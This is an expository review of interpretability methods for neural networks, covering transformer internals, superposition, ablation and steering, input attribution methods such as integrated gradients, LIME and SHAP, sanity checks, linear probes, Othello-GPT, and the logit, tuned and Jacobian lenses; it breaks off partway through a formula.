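# Interpretability methods for neural networks: explaining decisions and intervening on them

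## What it means to explain a neural network or to intervene on it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights (often billions of them), until the network's outputs fit the training data. Nobody designs the resulting procedure or writes it down. Anyone who has the weights can look at every number in the computation, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

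The oldest widely used methods explain a network's outputs without analyzing its internals. Saliency maps, for example, mark the pixels or words to which an output is most sensitive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) traces the development from these methods to ones that examine the internals, first with small classifiers that test what information a layer holds, and later with attempts to reconstruct the algorithm the network runs. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), researchers coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish work on internals from saliency methods. The distinction was never clear-cut, since people had studied internals for years before the name existed.

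Besides explaining a network's behavior, researchers now try to change it by intervening on the network's internals, instead of retraining the whole network or rewording the prompt. They often use the same tools for both aims.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model whose weights are openly available. After the words "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely continuation was "essential", with a probability of 0.75.

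To get there, the model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each holds an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer turns a token's vector x into x″ as follows:

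x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens through several heads that work in parallel. For the token "an", each head computes a relevance score for every token so far and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then applies a learned projection to those tokens' vectors, takes their weighted average, and adds a projection of the result to the vector of "an". That vector can then contain information about services and about playing a part, which the word "an" alone could not provide.

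The feed-forward block processes each token separately and has 14,336 neurons per layer in this model. In the standard design, a neuron compares the incoming vector with a fixed pattern of input weights and passes the result through a non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds its own fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to this number. "Activation" also refers more broadly to any number a network computes at some layer while processing an input. Unlike weights, activations are recomputed for each input.

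After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "an" by one more matrix, the unembedding, which yields a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that because layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The logit for "essential" is therefore also a sum, up to the rescaling, with one term per component, so one can ask how much a particular head or block contributed. They analyzed only toy transformers with at most two layers and left out feed-forward blocks, with which they reported much less success.

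### Directions, and neurons with several meanings

Many of the methods rest on the working assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding the direction from male to female to "king" gives a vector close to "queen". If a concept has a direction, a researcher can read the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along that direction, and can try to change the concept by adding or subtracting the direction.

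Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form of the assumption, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form is very hard to refute, and for the same reason it supports few predictions about new concepts or models. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of analogies like the one above and under 30% on a larger test. In two language models, researchers found directions for common pairings such as country and capital but none for rarer ones such as company and chief executive. A claim that a concept is a direction therefore needs to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data set.

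The directions that represent concepts do not always coincide with individual neurons. (The question hardly arises in the residual stream, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model.) Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not to any visual trait they share. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are hard to interpret, and so are the connections between them. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five relations.

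The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. A feature is a unit of the representation that responds to one recognisable thing. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition by training small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it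 kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1, these are also the readings along the other four directions. The non-linear function in these networks sets the negative readings to zero but leaves the two false readings of 0.31. Such errors are tolerable only when features rarely occur together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the neurons of large language models are less crowded with features than many had supposed.

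### Two questions that sort the methods

Interpretability methods differ in whether they change anything inside the network and, if they do, whether the researcher makes the change to learn something or to get different behaviour.

A read-only method leaves the network's internals unchanged. Read-only methods include saliency maps, which may alter the input but let the internals compute as usual, and methods that train a separate model on recorded activations. A testing intervention changes the internals to find out what a part does. The most common testing interventions are ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average, and activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. A change intended to alter the model's behaviour is called steering if it acts on activations while the model runs, and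 editing if it permanently alters the weights.

An experiment cannot be classified by its operation alone. Shilov and colleagues took the text "Diagnostic services play an" and set six neurons to zero, one in each of six layers in the first half of the model. The most likely next word became "crucial", with a probability of 0.33. After "an", these six neurons promote words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 texts ending in "an", switching them off changed the probability of the model's original top prediction by 0.42 on average, from a mean starting value of 0.57, while switching off six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. In the converse test, the team kept the six, together with four neurons that matter on a large share of all texts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The probability of the original top prediction then changed by only 0.08. The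 aim was to learn what the neurons do, not to make the model write "an crucial", so this is a testing intervention.

*Circuit Breaking* (2023) uses the same operation to improve a model's behavior. The researchers set 12 connections between components to zero, and the average toxicity of the model's responses to toxic prompts, as scored by an automatic classifier, fell from 0.458 to 0.328. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic text, it fell from 0.944 to 0.567. This is steering as long as the zeros apply to activations during a run, but writing them into the weights would make it editing.

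One project can also use methods from more than one class. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) first compares activations on toxic and neutral prompts to find the layers that differ most, which is read-only. It then suppresses those layers at run time, which is steering. The choice of layers rests on a correlation, but the drop in toxic output after the suppression gives a reason to think the layers matter.

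### Correlation and cause inside a model

Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, predicts from one layer whether a language model will refuse a request. The refusal may well depend on that layer's activations. But an earlier layer may instead encode some other property of the request, such as a mention of weapons, that affects those activations and also causes the refusal through a separate path. The probe would predict refusals equally well in either case.

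*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets this out using a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is association, where p(refusal | h), the probability of refusal given the activation h, differs from p(refusal). The next is intervention, written p(refusal | do(h := h̃)), the probability of refusal after someone sets the activation to a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as what change in h would have made the model refuse a prompt that got past its safeguards. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Moving up the levels is easier with networks than with most objects of study, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which no doctor can do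 with a patient. These experiments still cannot establish what all the untried changes would do.

In practice, a probe can read information that the model does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) concerns models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the true nesting depth can be computed at every point. Probes recovered depth and distance from the activations, even on inputs unlike the training data, but ablating the corresponding directions had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

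A poor probe result also does not show that a component has no effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer although probes found little there about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens for the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends following a probe with a test that selectively removes or changes the information, to see whether the later computation changes as expected.

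Tests that remove parts of a network can also mislead. When Shilov and colleagues removed the six "an" neurons one at a time, the predictions hardly changed, because the neurons back one another up. Removing all six wrecked the predictions. Someone who tested the neurons only one at a time would have concluded that none of them did anything. The list of "responsible" connections also depends partly on how they are removed. In *Circuit Breaking*, removing 12 connections by replacing activations with zeros reduced toxicity about as much as removing 84 by replacing activations with their averages. I think Joshi and colleagues are right that an ablation establishes the effect of that ablation on the prompts tried, not that the researcher has found the one mechanism.

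### How "Locate, Steer, and Improve" divides the field

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts much the same methods differently. The survey takes the standpoint of an engineer who wants to improve a model by first finding the components behind a behaviour and then acting on them. It therefore lists six localizing methods and three steering methods. The last column of the table sorts these nine methods by the two questions above.

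| Method | What the researcher does | Heading in the survey | Class by the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis | Ranks components by the size of their weights or activations | Localizing | Read-only |
| Gradient detection | Ranks components by how sensitive the output is to small changes in them | Localizing | Read-only |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to predict a property from activations | Localizing | Read-only |
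| Vocabulary projection | Applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation and lists the top tokens | Localizing | Read-only |
| Causal attribution | Ablates or patches a component and measures the change in output | Localizing | Testing intervention |
| Circuit discovery | Searches for a set of connections that suffices for a behaviour | Localizing | Testing intervention; read-only where gradients alone score the connections |
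| Amplitude manipulation | Zeroes, replaces or rescales a component's output | Steering | Steering |
| Vector arithmetic | Adds a vector to activations or to weights | Steering | Steering for activations, editing for weights |
| Targeted optimization | Retrains a chosen subset of the weights | Steering | Editing |

The schemes agree on the role of purpose. Zhang and colleagues write that ablation and patching are "operationally identical" whether used for causal attribution or for amplitude manipulation, and that only the objective differs.

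The survey's categories and the two questions differ most on localizing. The survey groups probes with ablations because both point to a component, but the two questions separate them because only ablation gives direct evidence about cause. An engineer who relied on probes in the bracket models would have located depth, acted on it, and changed almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues recognize this danger and describe probing as a way to rank candidates before causal attribution. They describe gradients similarly, as a first screening that takes little compute. The search for the "an" neurons followed that order, using gradients on ten million texts to find candidate groups of neurons and then ablation on new texts to test them. A reader who knows only that a method is "localizing" can't tell whether it finds candidates or tests them.

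The survey also uses "steering" more broadly, to include lasting changes to the weights. The distinction matters to operators because they can drop a steering vector at the next request, whereas a weight edit stays until someone reverses it.

Vector arithmetic is harder to classify. The survey lists it only under steering, but researchers also add a vector to activations to test whether a direction represents a concept. Lee and colleagues list the claim that adding a vector modifies the concept as one formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. Adding a vector to test this is as much a testing intervention as switching off the six neurons.

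The survey covers only dense language models, although the two questions apply to any network, including vision models. Its order of work also depends on the disputed assumption that locating a component helps to steer the behaviour.

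## Input attribution: scoring what a decision depended on

Input attribution scores each part of a single input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a review, by how much the network's output depended on it. A positive score means the part raised a particular output, such as the logit for "wolf", and a negative score means the part lowered it.

For a linear model, the scores are easy to find. If the output is 2·x1 + 5·x2 and the input is (3, 1), the first number contributes 6 and the second contributes 5, which add up to the output of 11. In a neural network, the effect of one part of the input usually depends on the other parts, so there is no single obvious way to divide the output among them. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP are widely used methods, and they can give different scores.

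### Gradient saliency maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) treats an image classifier as approximately linear near a given image. The method runs the image through the network, picks a class, and computes how fast the class score would change with each pixel value. This takes one backward pass of backpropagation, the algorithm used in training to work out how to adjust the weights. The result is a map showing, for each pixel, the largest rate of change among its three colour channels, ignoring sign.

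Saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues combined them with a standard segmentation algorithm to draw boxes around objects, using a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate in a 2013 competition was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations.

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in a value, which can differ greatly from the effect of the whole value. For example, the function f(x) = min(x, 1) outputs 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, so x accounts for all of the output at x = 2. But the function is flat there, so its gradient is 0. The outputs of real classifiers flatten in the same way once the input contains enough evidence for a class.

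Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by its gradient. This gives the right answer for linear models, but it still gives scores near zero where the function is flat, and it can count the same effect twice. For f = x1·x2 at (3, 2), the gradient is 2 for x1 and 3 for x2, so the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6. They total 12, but the output is 6.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided both problems by collecting gradients along a path instead of at one point. The path begins at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The score for part i is

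IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program computes the gradients at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points, averages them, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

For f = x1·x2 at (3, 2) with baseline (0, 0), the path is (3α, 2α) for α from 0 to 1. The gradient for x1 is 2α, which averages 1 along the path, so x1 scores 3 × 1 = 3. The gradient for x2 is 3α, which averages 1.5, so x2 scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The scores sum to 6, which equals f(3, 2) − f(0, 0). For f = min(x, 1) at x = 2 with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

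The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the computed total is far off, the program used too few points. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

The method can help debug a network. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a design flaw that made the network treat atoms identically if they had the same type and the same kinds of bond. In a network that classifies questions, the scores showed that the network used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

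### LIME

Gradients require access to the network's weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that needs only the outputs. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a single input:

1. Divide the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
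2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces removed or greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each piece, using no more than a set number of pieces.

The fifth step fits the linear model g, whose coefficients are the explanation, by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))². Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input, z′ is the list of pieces z retains, and π(z) is the weight of z.

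To test whether such explanations help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the same images with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect is large, though some of it may come from looking at the images a second time.

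In tests on small models whose workings were known, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered to the models' decisions. It can fail where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, or where the pieces it scores can't represent what the model used. For example, no selection of image patches will explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

### Shapley values and SHAP

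Economists met a similar problem when they asked how to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, imagines the participants joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over all possible orders. For inputs to a model, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

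N is the set of all n inputs, S is a subset of N that does not include i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A network can't run with an input missing, so v must specify what replaces it. The simplest choice, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley, is to set an absent input to its baseline value. For f = x1·x2 at (3, 2) with baseline (0, 0), the input added first contributes nothing, because the other is still 0, and the input added second contributes 6. Each input is second in half of the orders, so each scores 3, the same as with integrated gradients.

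Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller number throughout the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. The researchers called the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what experiment on the model could settle it.

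Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that, among explanations that score each input and add up the scores, a class that includes LIME, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

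Calculating Shapley values exactly for n inputs takes up to 2ⁿ combinations, more than a billion for 30 words. Lundberg and Lee's practical version, Kernel SHAP, runs LIME's regression with different weights. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives more weight to copies with very few or nearly all of the pieces, since these show most directly what one piece does alone or adds to the others. With these weights, the regression yields Shapley values.

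### The choice of baseline

Every score of this kind compares the input with an alternative, and the choice of alternative affects the score. If the baseline in the product example is (3, 0) instead of (0, 0), x1 does not change along the path and scores 0, while x2 receives the full 6. Both sets of scores are correct for their own baselines.

For real data, the right baseline is often unclear. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. With an all-zero baseline, a blood sugar of 0 would get a score of 0, although that level would be fatal. For the same reason, a black baseline gives a score of 0 to the black parts of a killer whale in an image. A blurred copy of the image avoids this but favours sharp detail, and random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines reduces the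 effect of these chance matches but still requires choosing a distribution to draw the baselines from.

SHAP is also ambiguous when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses only x1, and x2 is always an exact copy of it. If "absent" means that x1 takes a random value regardless of x2, then x2 gets a score of zero. If it means that x1 takes values consistent with x2, then knowing x2 reveals x1, and the two share the credit equally. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way, but their approximations usually assume that inputs are independent, which is equivalent to using the first definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that a Shapley value reported without its definition of v is underdetermined. It also argues that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers hide the choice or present one result as canonical. That seems right, though few people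 who look at a coloured map will know which baseline produced it.

### Sanity checks with randomised networks

A map can look convincing because it outlines the object, whether or not the network used that outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and looked at whether the maps changed. They then trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

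Plain gradients changed substantially in both checks, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave maps that hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model.

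Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. But the signs of the scores changed immediately, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible regardless of the gradients.

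Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to an earlier workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which compared only the scores' absolute values. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for any network, which pushes the correlation towards 1. Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly the same as when the image is multiplied by random numbers. The later paper also reports signed scores, so the two sides largely agree on the numbers. The remaining problem is with the display, since people see only the picture.

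Other replies questioned the sanity checks themselves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a digit is the only object in its image, so trained and untrained networks may both reasonably highlight it. They built a task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps marked only the espresso, while the untrained network's maps marked both. Guided backpropagation passed this test as easily as the plain gradient did.

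Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. The checks give very high scores to maps of pure noise, because such maps never resemble each other. They also penalize maps that stay the same when the upper layers are randomized, though a faithful map sometimes should. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomizing the weights above them cannot make the lake affect the output. When the researchers instead covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effects better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the sanity checks.

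*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes how saliency maps are computed rather than how they are tested. It compares each pixel's scores across all labels, which was enough for gradient times input to pass the checks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that the conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

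The principle behind the checks still holds despite these replies, and Yona and Greenfeld accept outright that a map cannot help to debug a model it does not depend on. A failed check is a reason to investigate a method on the task at hand. Passing a check shows little, and the checks cannot rank methods by quality.

### Tests that delete the input

The other common test, deletion, removes the parts of the input with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. This test also depends on a baseline, because something has to replace the removed parts. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied it to more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They proved that this happens even for linear models, where integrated gradients and gradient times input are among the best possible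 methods if zeros replace the deleted pixels, but the plain gradient is among the best if the test adds uniform noise instead.

The reverse test starts from an image made only of filling and inserts the top-scoring pixels. It gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. None of the existing fillings that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic. They built a new filling for each model, which improved this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

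### Attribution for large language models

Recent work applies the same tests to language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, evaluates token scores on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It zeroes either the top-ranked tokens or all the others, then measures the probability of the original answer.

Language models, unlike classifiers, write long answers one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a model works out an intermediate result and then uses it, a method that relates the final answer directly to the prompt misses that step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the generated text as well (its graph links tokens, not features inside the network). On two datasets and two models with 8 billion parameters, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons,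 by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%.

These gains are only as good as the deletion tests that measure them, and several papers from 2026 find fault with such tests on language models:

- Some tests use each token's score as its probability of staying in the prompt. A method that gives higher scores overall then retains more of the prompt and looks more faithful for that reason alone, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which proposes holding the amount of retained information constant.
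- A model may not need the deleted text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attributions for generated biographies and found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect with every method, because models can write plausible text from memory.
- A prompt full of gaps may confuse a model that has never seen one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training.

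Sundararajan and colleagues had the third worry about images in 2017, and it was one reason they argued from axioms rather than experiments.

One can also ask a language model what it relied on, but its statement is generated text and needs to be checked. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model a question with a piece of outside information and has it end its answer with a line naming what it used. The researchers compare this line with the information's measured influence on the answer, and count both omissions and false claims of reliance. They report that training on counterfactual cases makes such statements more accurate.

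Attribution for language models has better methods than a few years ago, but no settled way of showing that they are right. Srinivas (2026) makes the same complaint about the whole field in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. After thousands of papers, the field has no agreed definition of feature attribution and no standard evaluation, and most papers at the main conferences still propose new methods.

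### Altered inputs, unaltered internals

LIME and SHAP fall between observing and experimenting. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes explanation techniques in general as systematic ways of analysing the outputs of a black box. LIME and SHAP do this by changing the input thousands of times and recording what happens, which is an experiment and gives causal evidence about how the output responds to the input. But none of the four methods changes the network's internals, so all are read-only. They can show that a classifier responds to snow, but not which neurons detect the snow or what switching those neurons off would do.

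Input attribution methods offer no control over the model itself, but a user who learns which words drove an answer can reword the prompt, and a developer can change the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues changed the training data for a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. It was 94% accurate on posts from the same source but only 57.3% accurate on websites about religion. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of many atheist posts. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning read the explanations and marked words to remove. Each final classifier came after three rounds of this, which removed about 200 words on average. Retraining without those words improved accuracy on the websites.

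## Probes and lenses: reading concepts from a model's activations

Unlike input attribution, probes and lenses translate a network's internal activations into terms a person can read. A probe is trained on labelled examples to detect a property that the researcher chose in advance. A lens describes an activation with words from the model's own vocabulary, so it needs no labels.

### Linear probes

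A linear probe predicts a property of the input from the activations at one layer. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many texts, some with the property and some without, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits a vector w and a constant b so that

p(property | h) = σ(w·h + b)

matches the labels as closely as possible. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the property varies along the direction w.

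An accurate probe can find information that the model never uses, as the models trained on bracket sequences showed. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and all later layers use only the first. The second has no effect on the output, yet a probe with w = (0, 1) reads it perfectly. Real residual streams have thousands of coordinates, and some of the information in them is left over from the input or matters only for other predictions.

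A powerful probe may also compute the property itself, since activations that only record the words of a text contain, in principle, everything that can be computed from those words. Keeping the probe linear limits how much it can compute. Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights to measure how well it does when the network has learned nothing.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of probes involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the state of the whole board, which a list of past moves does not show directly.

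In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. It saw only lists of moves, each represented by one of 60 tokens, and was not given the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

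Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board or had learned many statistical rules about which moves follow which. They trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

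They then edited the represented board. To flip a disc, they held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's reading matched the new board. They repeated this at successive layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the old board from the earlier moves. Finally, they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network could not have seen such boards in training, so these results are strong evidence that it uses the represented board to choose its moves.

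The linear probes performed poorly because they were trained to read whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes read the board almost without error, and adding or subtracting their directions in the model's activations changed the predicted moves as expected.

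The two descriptions contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but they are not equally easy to read. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m·s, where +1 means black. No weighted sum of m and s equals their product, so a linear probe for colour fails even if both numbers are easy to read. The non-linear probe had been doing this multiplication itself. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher defined the property differently from how the network encodes it.

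Othello suits this kind of test because the rules determine the true board after every move, so researchers can label each position correctly. They don't have such labels for most of what a language model might represent, and a probe can find only the concepts they thought to look for.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, avoids the need for labels. It takes the activation at an intermediate layer ℓ, skips all the remaining layers and applies the model's final steps straight away:

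logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final rescaling. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the few most likely. This can work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an intermediate activation has the same form as a final one.

*J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the top tokens are possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

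The logit lens assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This assumption is less accurate in layers further from the output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the method is unreliable in early layers, is biased towards certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens to correct for this. It inserts a trained step before the unembedding, replacing h_ℓ with A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ. At each layer, training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This training requires no human labels.

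Training the tuned lens to predict the model's output brings back a weakness of probes, because the lens can learn to use clues that the model itself has not yet turned into an answer. In one test on an Anthropic model, the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network and ranked "Mars" lower. In the first third of the network, its matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

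### The Jacobian lens

These tests come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, whose title alludes to a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic released the paper on July 6, 2026, with a shorter account, *A global workspace in language models*. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change at one layer affects what the model writes.

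A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if someone slightly changed each number at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over many texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

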